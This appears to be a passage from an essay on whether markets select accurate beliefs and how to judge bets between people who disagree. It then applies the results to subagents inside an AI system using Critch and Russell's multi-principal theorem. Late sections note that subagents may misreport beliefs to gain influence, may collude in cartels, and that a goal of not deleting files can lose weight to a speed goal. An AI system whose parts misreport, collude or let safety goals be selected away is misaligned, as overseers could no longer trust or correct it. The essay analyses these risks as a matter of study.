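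### Laboratory experiments

Experimenters can fix the true probabilities and the available bets, which solves most of the problems with data from real markets. Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, tested the hypothesis directly. Participants divided their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on the Monty Hall problem. In its usual form, a prize is behind one of three doors. After you choose a door, the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another with no prize behind it and offers you the chance to switch. Most people think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize, but the probability that it is behind the other unopened door is two thirds.

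The error is large by the standards of this subject. In a market of traders with logarithmic utility, someone who believed a probability was one half when it was two thirds would typically lose half of their relative wealth in about 12 rounds. Kendall and Oprea wanted to know whether biased people would save enough to make up for such losses, like the optimist who saved more and outgrew the accurate trader in an incomplete market.

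In the main version of the experiment, most participants formed severely biased beliefs and also consumed too much, while the minority with correct beliefs consumed close to the best amount. Bad bets and overspending therefore both hurt the biased group. Because the experimenters knew the right answer and could observe saving separately, this is evidence that selection favors accurate beliefs, and not only that some people lose. However, the experiment used only one puzzle, and whatever helps people solve it may also help them plan their spending. In a market where accuracy depended on inside knowledge, traders with accurate beliefs might not be better at planning their spending.

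Markets can also give accurate people more influence without shifting wealth to them, because people who doubt their own answer may bet less or stay out. Enke, Graeber and Oprea, in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, tested this in betting markets, auctions and committees, using 15 reasoning tasks that people often get wrong. Self-selection greatly reduced the error in the group's result for some tasks and made no difference for others. Much of the variation depended on whether people knew when they were likely to be wrong. Where confident people were more often right, self-selection reduced the group's error before anyone lost money, but where confidence was a poor guide, only later losses could have reduced the influence of those who were wrong.

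## Whether bets between people who disagree are good for them

When Ann and Bob bet on the coin, each expects to gain, so the bet makes both better off by the usual definition. But Bob is wrong, and he will lose almost everything if he keeps betting. Economists generally favour complete markets because competitive trade in them is Pareto optimal. According to Blume and colleagues, arguments for privatising state pensions and against regulating finance rely partly on this result. They think Pareto optimality is the wrong standard when people hold different beliefs.

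### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Suppose two people must choose between two policies. Policy A leads to outcome a if a certain event happens and to outcome b if it does not, and policy B does the reverse. One person wants a and gives the event a probability of 0.99. The other wants b and gives it a probability of 0.01. Each thinks policy A has a 99 per cent chance of producing the outcome they want, so both choose it, although one of them is bound to be disappointed. If they agreed on the event's probability, they would prefer different policies, unless that probability was 0.5, in which case neither would have a preference.

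The decision theorist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that both want a war because each is confident of winning. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that an outside observer, such as a government, needs a reason to defer to a unanimous preference. The preference alone isn't enough, since people also prefer to go on smoking. The observer must therefore look at people's reasons, and if those contradict each other, the agreement counts neither for nor against a policy.

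Mongin's argument does not assume that anyone is irrational. It applies to bets for money because Ann and Bob agree to bet even though they rank "Ann gets paid" and "Bob gets paid" in opposite orders.

### Optimal by the traders' beliefs but not under the truth

Blume and colleagues also judge allocations by expected utilities calculated from the true probabilities. Their Proposition 1 concerns two traders who assign different probabilities to some sequence of events. If an allocation gives both traders something to consume and is Pareto optimal under their own beliefs, it is not Pareto optimal under the true probabilities, whatever they are.

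The proof uses the same first-order condition as the theorem on complete markets. As before, B_i is the probability that trader i gave to a run of t events. If the allocation is optimal by the traders' own beliefs, then after any such run the ratio of trader i's marginal utility to trader j's equals B_j/B_i times a factor that is the same for every run of that length. If the allocation is also optimal under the true probabilities, a similar condition holds, perhaps with a different factor, but with the true probability in place of both B_i and B_j. The true probability cancels, so the ratio of marginal utilities must be the same after every run of length t, and therefore B_j/B_i must be too. But each trader's probabilities for all these runs add up to 1, so a constant ratio would have to equal 1, and the traders would agree.

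The proposition holds even if one of the traders is exactly right. It also implies that when two traders are equally patient and one's consumption tends to zero, the outcome is not optimal under the true probabilities. An optimal allocation keeps the ratio of their marginal utilities constant, so with a bounded endowment neither trader's consumption can tend to zero.

Which allocation would be better depends on the truth. Suppose Vera believes that heads has a probability of 0.6 and Walt believes 0.4. Both have logarithmic utility, and each has a safe income of 0.5. If they can bet, Vera will consume 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails, and Walt the reverse. If the true probability is p, betting changes Vera's expected utility by

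p log(0.6/0.5) + (1 − p) log(0.4/0.5),

which is negative if p is below log 1.25 / log 1.5, or about 0.55. By symmetry, Walt loses from betting if p is above 0.45. So the even split is better for both only when the true probability is within about 0.05 of one half. If p is 0.6, betting gains Vera 0.020 and costs Walt 0.061.

In that case, both would still be better off if Walt gave Vera 0.02 units whichever way the coin landed. But if p is 0.4, Vera has to pay Walt instead. A regulator who knows no more about the coin than they do cannot tell which payment to order.

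### What restrictions on trade achieved in simulations

Blume and colleagues therefore looked for restrictions that work reasonably well across many possible true probabilities. They simulated two people with a relative risk aversion of 2 and a discount factor of 0.96. Each year a coin toss decides which of them earns twice as much as the other, so they have a good reason to insure each other and can also bet on the toss.

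In one example with a fair coin and all bets available, one person knows the coin is fair, and the other gives a probability of 0.55 to the side that brings them the low income. After 100 years, the mistaken person's consumption has typically fallen only from 49.3 to 43.2 per cent of the total, but this harms them as much as consuming 6.45 per cent less forever. They blame their losses on bad luck and expect to do well from then on.

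Blume and colleagues compared markets by how the worse-off person fared in the worst case, letting each person's belief lie anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. The table shows their results as the steady consumption that person would value equally, as a percentage of average income. With a fair coin, perfect insurance and no speculation, the figure would be 100 per cent.

| Market | True chance is 0.5 | True chance is anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 |
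|---|---|---|
| All bets, no restrictions | 93.5% | 78.6% |
| A bond only | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| All bets, with debts of at most two years' income | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| All bets, with a tax on trading | 96.2% | 89.5% |

The bond-only market does best because people can still save for bad years but can hardly bet on their disagreement. The tax does less well because it also makes insurance expensive and slows the recovery of people who have lost money. The best debt limit is 36 per cent of a year's income, just above the 33 per cent that people with the same beliefs would borrow to insure each other.

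In a long simulation, lowering the debt limit from sixteen years' income to two raises the mistaken person's average consumption from 0.284 to 0.483, but it also makes the price of the bond four times as volatile. Restrictions also let inaccurate traders survive, so their errors continue to affect the price.

The size of the benefit depends on how one judges the markets. A worst-case standard favours restrictions, because outcomes vary most when people can bet freely. If the coin is fair and traders' beliefs about it lie between 0.49 and 0.51, the unrestricted market does better than the bond-only market. Total income is fixed in these simulations, so restrictions cannot discourage production or investment. Blume and colleagues consider this the most important limitation of their analysis. I would add that bad years in the simulations are temporary, which makes savings a good substitute for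 insurance.

### Two criteria that do not need the true probabilities

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, start from a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Stiglitz thought the probability that it was natural down was 0.9, and Wilson thought it was 0.1. The loser would pay the winner 100 dollars, and the winner would spend 50 dollars replacing the pillow, which they had to cut open to check. Each expected to gain 35 dollars, but together they were certain to lose 50 dollars, whatever the filling was.

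Brunnermeier and colleagues treat every weighted average of the traders' beliefs as a reasonable belief. An allocation is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under each reasonable belief, some other allocation would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The better allocation can differ from one belief to the next. Under Stiglitz's belief, for example, it would be better for Wilson to give him 80 dollars and leave the pillow alone, while under Wilson's belief it would be better for Stiglitz to give Wilson the 80 dollars. Vera and Walt's bet is inefficient in the same way. If the criterion gives everyone equal weight, it can also compare two allocations directly. Betting lowers the sum of Vera's and Walt's expected utilities by 0.041 whatever the true probability is.

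The criterion gives no answer when a bet produces a total gain under some reasonable beliefs and a total loss under others. Suppose Wilson puts the chance that the pillow is poisonous at 0.9, Stiglitz puts it at 0.1, and getting rid of a poisonous pillow is worth 100 dollars to the public. The bet then produces a total gain if the chance is above one third and a total loss if it is below. The criterion therefore cannot rank the bet against not betting, and Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening.

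Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, keep the requirement that everyone involved prefers the change by their own beliefs, and add that everyone must also prefer it under some single shared belief. Suppose an inventor thinks a start-up has a 0.9 chance of making a 10 million dollar profit. An investor who thinks the chance is 0.3 puts up the 1 million dollars it needs in return for half the profit. The deal passes, because both would want it under any shared probability above one sixth.

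Risk-averse people who share a belief would not all accept a pure bet, meaning a bet on an event that does not affect their incomes. Each would accept only if the bet raised their expected income, but a bet only moves money between them, so under a shared belief it cannot raise everyone's expected income.

A regulator can apply this test without knowing what the traders believe. Gilboa and colleagues imagine one asking whether a pension fund and an investment bank could both expect to gain from a proposed trade if they held the same beliefs. But the test cannot recommend undoing a bet, because the bettors, given their own beliefs, still prefer to keep it.

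| Change | Belief-neutral criterion | No-betting criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Vera and Walt bet their safe incomes | Worse | No ranking |
| The pillow bet | Worse | No ranking |
| The pillow bet, with possible poison | No ranking | No ranking |
| The start-up deal | Better | Better |
| Vera and Walt start with risky incomes and trade | Better, but still inefficient | Better |

In the last row, Vera starts with 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, and Walt with the reverse. They trade to the same 0.6 and 0.4 as before. Most of this trade is insurance, so the whole trade passes the no-betting criterion, including the part that is speculation.

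The two criteria also differ over which beliefs count. Gilboa and colleagues allow any belief, arguing that if some traders are wrong, all may be. This can let in far-fetched beliefs. In one of their examples, two people each put 2 units into a venture that returns 3 units to one of them and nothing to the other or, in a case both consider impossible, 4 units to each. The venture passes the no-betting criterion because of that case, even though it turns their combined 4 units into 3 under every mixture of their actual beliefs.

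An example from Mongin shows how considering only people's beliefs can mislead. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains few white balls, and neither sees the other's draw. Anyone who draws white thinks the two of them probably drew one white ball in total. If both report this belief, an observer can work out that both drew white, even though any weighted average of their beliefs would still make one the probable total.

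### The case for letting people bet

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences in Beliefs*, asks why society should stop two consenting adults from betting when they know that they disagree and the bet hurts nobody else. He is more open to stopping people with a gambling addiction. He sees no good reason to respect people's tastes but not their beliefs, since both are part of what they want.

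People's choices alone do not always show whether they bet because their beliefs are mistaken or because money matters more to them in some outcomes than in others. Bob, who thinks the coin is fair, bets exactly like somebody who knows that heads has a probability of 0.6 but values money one and a half times as much after tails. Blume and colleagues accept this point. But other evidence can help. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest asking people why they are betting. They also point to investors who buy shares in their own employer and tend to lose money on them. These purchases add to the risk the investors already face, and the losses suggest that they have no inside knowledge, so mistaken beliefs are a likely explanation.

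Duffie's practical objection is harder to answer. The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl have proposed an agency that would approve financial products only if people were likely to use them more for insurance than for gambling. Duffie doubts that regulators could tell speculation from hedging, from trading on better information, or from the work of dealers who buy whatever their clients want to sell. The no-betting test avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on motives, but a regulator would still need to know what other risks each party faces and how willing it is to bear risk.

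Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, prove that a regulator who follows three rules must allow every voluntary trade:

1. Approve any trade between people who share a belief and all expect to gain.
2. If several such trades are acceptable separately, approve them together.
3. If two unrelated trades are acceptable together, approve each of them alone.

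Their argument works for Vera and Walt if we add two people with risky incomes. Xena shares Vera's belief and earns much more after heads, while Yuri shares Walt's belief and earns much more after tails. Vera insures Xena by taking 0.1 from her after heads and paying her 0.1 after tails, and Walt insures Yuri in the opposite direction. Under the first two rules, the regulator approves both trades together. But the result is the same as if Vera had bet with Walt, and Xena and Yuri had insured each other. By the third rule, the regulator must therefore allow Vera and Walt's bet on its own.

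The third rule is open to question. When Xena and Yuri are present, Vera and Walt take on risks that Xena and Yuri want to get rid of, but without Xena and Yuri the same payments only create risk. The no-betting criterion keeps the third rule but breaks the second, because it would approve each insurance trade separately and reject the two together. It would reject them together because no single belief makes both Vera and Walt want their side.

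Betting can also benefit people by revealing information. Brunnermeier and colleagues model two traders, one of whom can pay to find out whether their incomes depend on an uncertain event. The other learns the answer for free from the trades that follow. If the traders share the same beliefs, the information is worth twice as much to the pair as to the one who pays, so that trader may not buy it even when its value to both exceeds its cost. Disagreement makes the information more valuable to the buyer, who can use it to bet more aggressively, but less valuable to the pair, because the extra betting makes their consumption riskier. Moderate disagreement can therefore lead the trader to buy information that is worth its cost to the pair, while strong disagreement can lead the trader to pay more than it is worth to them both.

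Economists have not settled how large these effects are in practice. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that proposals range from subsidies for gathering information to taxes on transactions. People who never bet may also rely on market prices as forecasts, and a betting limit that protects Bob can leave the price at 0.55 when the event's probability is 0.60.

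## What the results imply for disagreeing subagents in one AI system

Ann and Bob could also be two of several subagents in one AI system, each with its own prior and goals. Suppose the subagents can trade influence over what the system does. Ann might accept less influence after tails in return for more after heads. If influence moves between subagents as wealth moves between traders, the system would end up acting on the prior of its most accurate subagent.

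Some researchers already design learning systems that choose their actions through a market of subagents. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) call these "market-based agents" in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*. But the theorem most directly relevant to disagreeing subagents concerns a machine that several people share.

### A machine that serves people with different beliefs

In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell study how a machine should act for several *principals*, the people, companies or states it serves. They hope to make sharing a powerful AI system attractive enough that rival nations will not race to build their own. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that if the principals have the same beliefs, a Pareto optimal machine maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell prove that fixed weights are not enough when beliefs differ.

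In their example, a robot will divide a cake between two people, here called Zoe and Adam. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Zoe is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Adam is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Zoe when it is red and to Adam when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. No fixed weights can give them both 27, because with fixed weights the colour doesn't affect whom the robot has reason to favour.

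The weights must therefore depend on what the robot sees. Write w_j for principal j's initial weight, and P_j for the probability that j's prior gave to everything the machine has observed, given the actions it took. Critch and Russell's theorem is that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some initial weights, the machine always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[U₂],

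where E_j[U_j] is principal j's expected utility, calculated with j's own updated beliefs. If Zoe and Adam start with equal weights, a red cake leaves her with 0.45 and him with 0.05. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, so she gets it all. If each had been only 60 per cent sure, giving her the cake would score 9, and the robot would split it whatever its colour.

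The proof starts from the fact that the machine can choose at random between policies before it begins. The pairs of expected utilities that it can offer the principals therefore form a convex shape, and every point on the outer edge maximises some weighted sum of the two. A Pareto optimal policy must maximise such a sum. (The converse strictly needs both weights to be positive. A robot that gave Adam no weight might waste chances to help him at no cost to Zoe.)

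Critch and Russell then construct a single decision problem with the same solution. A hidden coin first picks one principal, with probabilities w₁ and w₂. The world then works as that principal believes, and only that principal's utility counts. Any policy's expected utility in this problem equals the weighted sum, so a Pareto optimal machine behaves like an ordinary agent that does not know which principal the coin picked. After each history, such an agent should choose the best action given its current beliefs. By Bayes' rule, its probability that the coin picked principal j is proportional to w_j × P_j, which gives the theorem.

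The theorem also assumes that the machine remembers everything and that the principals know each other's priors but still disagree. If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂, so the weights stay in the same ratio and Harsanyi's result follows.

### The planner's condition again

Suppose that the machine divides some resource between the principals at every step, and that each principal adds up the utility of each step with a discount factor β_j. After t observations, principal j's share c_j contributes w_j × P_j × β_j^t × u_j(c_j) to the sum that the machine maximises. At the best division, moving a little from one principal to the other cannot help, so

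w₁ × P₁ × β₁^t × u₁′(c₁) = w₂ × P₂ × β₂^t × u₂′(c₂).

This is the planner's first-order condition from the theorem on complete markets, with w in place of λ and P in place of B. The connection between the two sets of results is an inference, but the algebra strongly supports it. A Pareto optimal machine shifts resources between its principals in the same way as a complete market shifts consumption between traders, so the same survival indices determine which principals end up with nothing. With logarithmic utility and equal patience, the principals' shares equal the probabilities of the hidden coin, just as traders' wealth shares equal a forecaster's probabilities.

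The theorem does not determine the initial weights, which correspond to initial wealth. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a machine that serves one player and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, so the players must still bargain over the initial weights.

### An experiment on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell tested the rule on a small grid that represents a frozen lake. The first principal wants the machine to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice makes moves fail with probability 0.2. Desai et al. computed an approximately optimal policy, using 331 sample belief states, and then ran it in a world matching each principal's beliefs.

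When every move succeeded, the machine first headed for goal 2, but after eight moves it turned and went to goal 1. Each success multiplies the first principal's weight relative to the second's by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiply it by about 6. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the machine went to goal 2.

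Desai and colleagues also asked whether the losing side would want to back out. At each point on the route, they ran 100 simulations that assumed the losing principal's beliefs were true, to estimate the payoff it still expected. The second principal's expected payoff stayed high until the machine turned, then fell sharply. By then the machine was already heading for the other goal. The experiment illustrates the rule in two runs. Its principals were only sets of beliefs and goals, so it cannot show whether real ones would keep to the agreement.

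### From principals to subagents

Critch and Russell's principals are outside the machine. Critch comes closer to subagents when he briefly discusses people who unknowingly act on a mixture of several outlooks. Such a person would gradually come to favour one set of values, and Critch suggests that this might feel like "finding an answer" to a moral question.

Treating subagents as traders or principals, as this section does, is an inference. So are the predictions about subagents below, except where a source tested them.

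| In a market | In an AI system |
|---|---|
| Trader | Subagent with its own prior and goals |
| Wealth share | The subagent's share of influence over the system's actions |
| Consumption | How far the system's current actions serve the subagent's goals |
| Saving | Giving up influence now in order to have more later |
| Arrow security | An agreement to shift influence if the system observes a certain event |
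| Price | The rate at which subagents exchange influence after one event for influence after another |

### What the subagents can bet on

The complete-markets theorem applies if subagents can make an agreement about every event. Critch and Russell's machine meets this condition for everything it observes, because its policy can depend on its whole history. It cannot settle disagreements about things it never observes, so errors about those can last forever. Influence matters only where goals compete. If the system can fully serve both Ann's goals and Bob's, a shift in their weights doesn't change what it does.

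Many designs would offer subagents far fewer bets. If subagents can only save influence for later, the results for incomplete markets apply, and an inaccurate subagent can win by saving too much, as Blume and Easley's optimist does. This would favour subagents that overestimate what saved influence will get them if γ is below 1, and those that underestimate it if γ is above 1.

### Patience

Subagents with different goals may well care about the future to different degrees. By the survival index, a patient subagent can then outlast a more accurate one. Engineers who train AI systems by reinforcement learning commonly set a discount factor for each step. Suppose Ann's is 0.99, and another subagent believes the chance of heads is 0.55 but has a discount factor of 0.999. With one toss per step, this subagent loses 0.005 a step through inaccuracy and gains 0.009 through patience, so Ann vanishes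 although she is right about the coin.

As with traders, patience matters much less if subagents discount by calendar time and bet often. If Ann's discount factor is 0.95 a year and she bets every hour, even a perfectly patient rival needs a belief between roughly 0.598 and 0.602 to outlast her. A patient subagent is therefore most likely to outlast a more accurate one in a system whose subagents disagree about few things or settle their bets slowly.

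### Whether a subagent can lose everything

Critch and Russell's rule does not restore a weight that has shrunk. A designer could instead renew the subagents' budgets. Bob would then be like a trader who cannot pledge his future income, and his errors would affect the system indefinitely. If the designer restored equal influence every 100 tosses, the system's probability of heads would start each cycle at 0.55, typically climb to about 0.588, and then drop back to 0.55.

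A guaranteed minimum would distort the system's forecasts less. If Bob's share could never fall below 1 per cent, it would be under 10 per cent most of the time, so the system's probability would usually lie between 0.59 and 0.60. Given their initial beliefs, both Ann and Bob would prefer no guarantee, because it rules out bets that each expects to win.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a system in which subagents do go bankrupt. The subagents share a language model but have different prompts. At each step of a task, every subagent whose prompt fits the situation enters an auction with a fixed bid. The highest bidder acts, collects any reward, and pays its bid to the subagent that acted before it. A subagent therefore profits if it leaves the task in a state that others will pay to continue from. Every subagent also pays rent from time to time, so none can survive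 for long on savings alone. The system removes subagents with negative wealth and replaces them with new ones, whose prompts are modified versions of those of rich or failed subagents.

On a set of mathematics problems, a population of subagents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in its best run. Its average over several runs was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent scored by a single unrestricted agent with the same model. On financial research tasks the population averaged 52.5 per cent, which fell to 26.0 per cent when Qi and colleagues stopped creating new subagents from failed ones. Adding new subagents mattered at least as much as removing failed ones.

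Qi and colleagues also prove a selection theorem, which assumes stable payoffs and a steady chance that a nearly ideal newcomer will appear. In a recurring situation, the highest bid among the surviving subagents ends up within a small margin of what acting is worth to the best available subagent. Subagents that bid more than their actions are worth disappear. This process selects for useful actions and accurate bids, so a subagent could survive with badly wrong beliefs about everything else.

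### Whether there are enough independent bets

If the system settled one toss every minute, Bob's influence would typically fall to a thousandth of Ann's in under six hours, whereas investors who misjudge economic growth can take centuries to lose half their relative wealth. But if two subagents agree about everyday matters and disagree only about one event decades away, their relative influence doesn't change until that event.

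In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) measured accuracy and wealth in a betting market among copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. Three copies bet on the same hidden fact. One saw it correctly, and the other two saw signals that were wrong 10 per cent and 25 per cent of the time. The winners divided the pooled stakes in proportion to what they had bet on the right answer. After 40 rounds, the copy with the perfect signal had at least 99.9 per cent of the wealth in each of five runs.

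This is about what the theory predicts. The better-informed copy's log wealth should grow 0.325 a round faster than that of the copy with 10 per cent errors, giving it a lead of about 440,000 to 1 after 40 rounds. In a separate test, Qian asked copies for their probabilities and calculated what betting on those probabilities would earn. The difference in growth between any two copies matched the difference in their information to within 0.046 a round, just inside the 0.05 limit Qian had set in advance.

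Another failed prediction was that two copies with the same signal would end up equally rich. They did so in only two of the four runs that gave a usable result. The copies staked everything, so a single round in which they bet differently could permanently wipe out one of them. A subagent can therefore lose all its influence by betting recklessly, even when it is as well informed as its rivals. Qian's study used only one model and a world of eight possible states, and its agents differed in what they saw rather than in stubborn priors.

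Subagents built from the same model may also disagree too little for selection to work. Selection cannot correct an error that every subagent makes, since none of them bets against it. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gave ten language-model agents 100 dollars each and let them carry their wealth through 50 questions, so that accurate agents would have more to bet. The agents tended to be wrong together on hard questions and right together on easy ones.

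### A few large subagents

In a system with only a few subagents, each may take into account that its own trades move the price. Leoni's result suggests that the ability to move prices would not by itself keep an inaccurate subagent from losing all its wealth, but the result covers only one strategic trader among price-takers.

Critch and Russell's rule requires no prices, but it does require the subagents' true beliefs and goals, and Critch warns that subagents may have reasons to misreport both. Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal weights and logarithmic utility, the machine will divide one resource after a single toss, and Bob reports his belief honestly. Ann does best by reporting 0.567 instead of her true belief, 0.6. She then bets a little less and gets better terms, as a large trader does by holding back to avoid moving the price. If she did this on every toss, Bob would lose influence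 about a tenth more slowly.

Subagents can also collude. Qi and colleagues show that payments within a cartel cancel out, so bankruptcy does not remove a cartel that at least breaks even against everyone else. Selection would then act on the cartel as a whole, and the cartel could protect members whose own actions lose money.

All these predictions also assume that the bets resolve and that the subagents cannot influence the outcomes they bet on.

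### One probability from several subagents

An outside observer could take such a system for a single coherent forecaster from the first step. With logarithmic utility and a fixed total of influence, the market price updates by Bayes' rule, as Beygelzimer and colleagues prove for Kelly bettors. When Ann and Bob have equal influence, the system exchanges influence after heads for influence after tails as though heads had a probability of 0.55. Neither believes that probability, but both have traded until they don't want to trade any more at that rate. After 100 typical tosses, the system's probability of heads is 0.588, and Bob still has 12 per cent of the influence.

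Coherent behaviour is therefore poor evidence that one subagent has taken over or that the subagents agree. Some subagents may survive permanently, as Gail did by learning which of two coins she faced. In simulations by Easley and colleagues, two learners coexisted when both had the truth among the hypotheses they considered, and the luck and skill of their early forecasts determined how they divided the wealth from then on. A subagent that holds a range of probabilities instead of a single one could also survive by declining to bet, if the total at stake does not depend on chance.

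A single probability may not justify all of the system's choices when subagents cannot trade. Suppose the system must prepare a project for either heads or tails. Preparing for heads yields 1 unit if heads comes up, and preparing for tails yields 1.3 units if tails comes up. If the units are a resource that Ann and Bob trade freely, the system uses a probability of 0.55 for heads and prepares for tails, because 0.45 × 1.3 is more than 0.55. If the project matters only to Ann and she cannot trade what it produces, Critch and Russell's rule uses her belief of 0.6, and the system prepares for heads. For an identical project that matters only to Bob, the system prepares for tails, and no single probability of heads would justify both choices.

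### Goals that lose weight along with forecasts

An ordinary forecaster who finds that one of two theories predicts badly stops using it. A Pareto optimal machine also stops pursuing the goals of whoever held that theory. Critch stresses that this follows from Pareto optimality and is not an extra assumption. If the players did not let priorities shift in this way, they would be turning down bets that each of them wants to make.

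Suppose Ann's goal is to finish tasks quickly and Bob's is to avoid deleting anybody's files. Bob is wrong about the coin. Although the coin has nothing to do with files, after 1,000 typical tosses his goal has less than a 500-millionth of the weight of Ann's whenever the two goals conflict. The mathematics doesn't make good forecasters likely to have good goals. Bob could protect his goal by learning from the tosses, as Gail does, because his weight shrinks only while his forecasts are worse than Ann's.

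Selection can also favour undesirable traits that a market does not directly reward. This happened in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), where a population of 20 language-model agents answered arithmetic problems for money, and modified copies replaced those that went bankrupt.

A designer could let subagents bet for weight in the system's forecasts while keeping the weights on their goals fixed. Zoe and Adam would reject this design at the start, because their robot would then split every cake and each of them expects more from the bet. But they expect more only because they disagree. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet gives them a combined utility of 30 and the split gives them 40. Blume and colleagues object to judging markets by the traders' own conflicting beliefs for the same reason, and their objection applies equally to an AI system that settles bets between its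 subagents.
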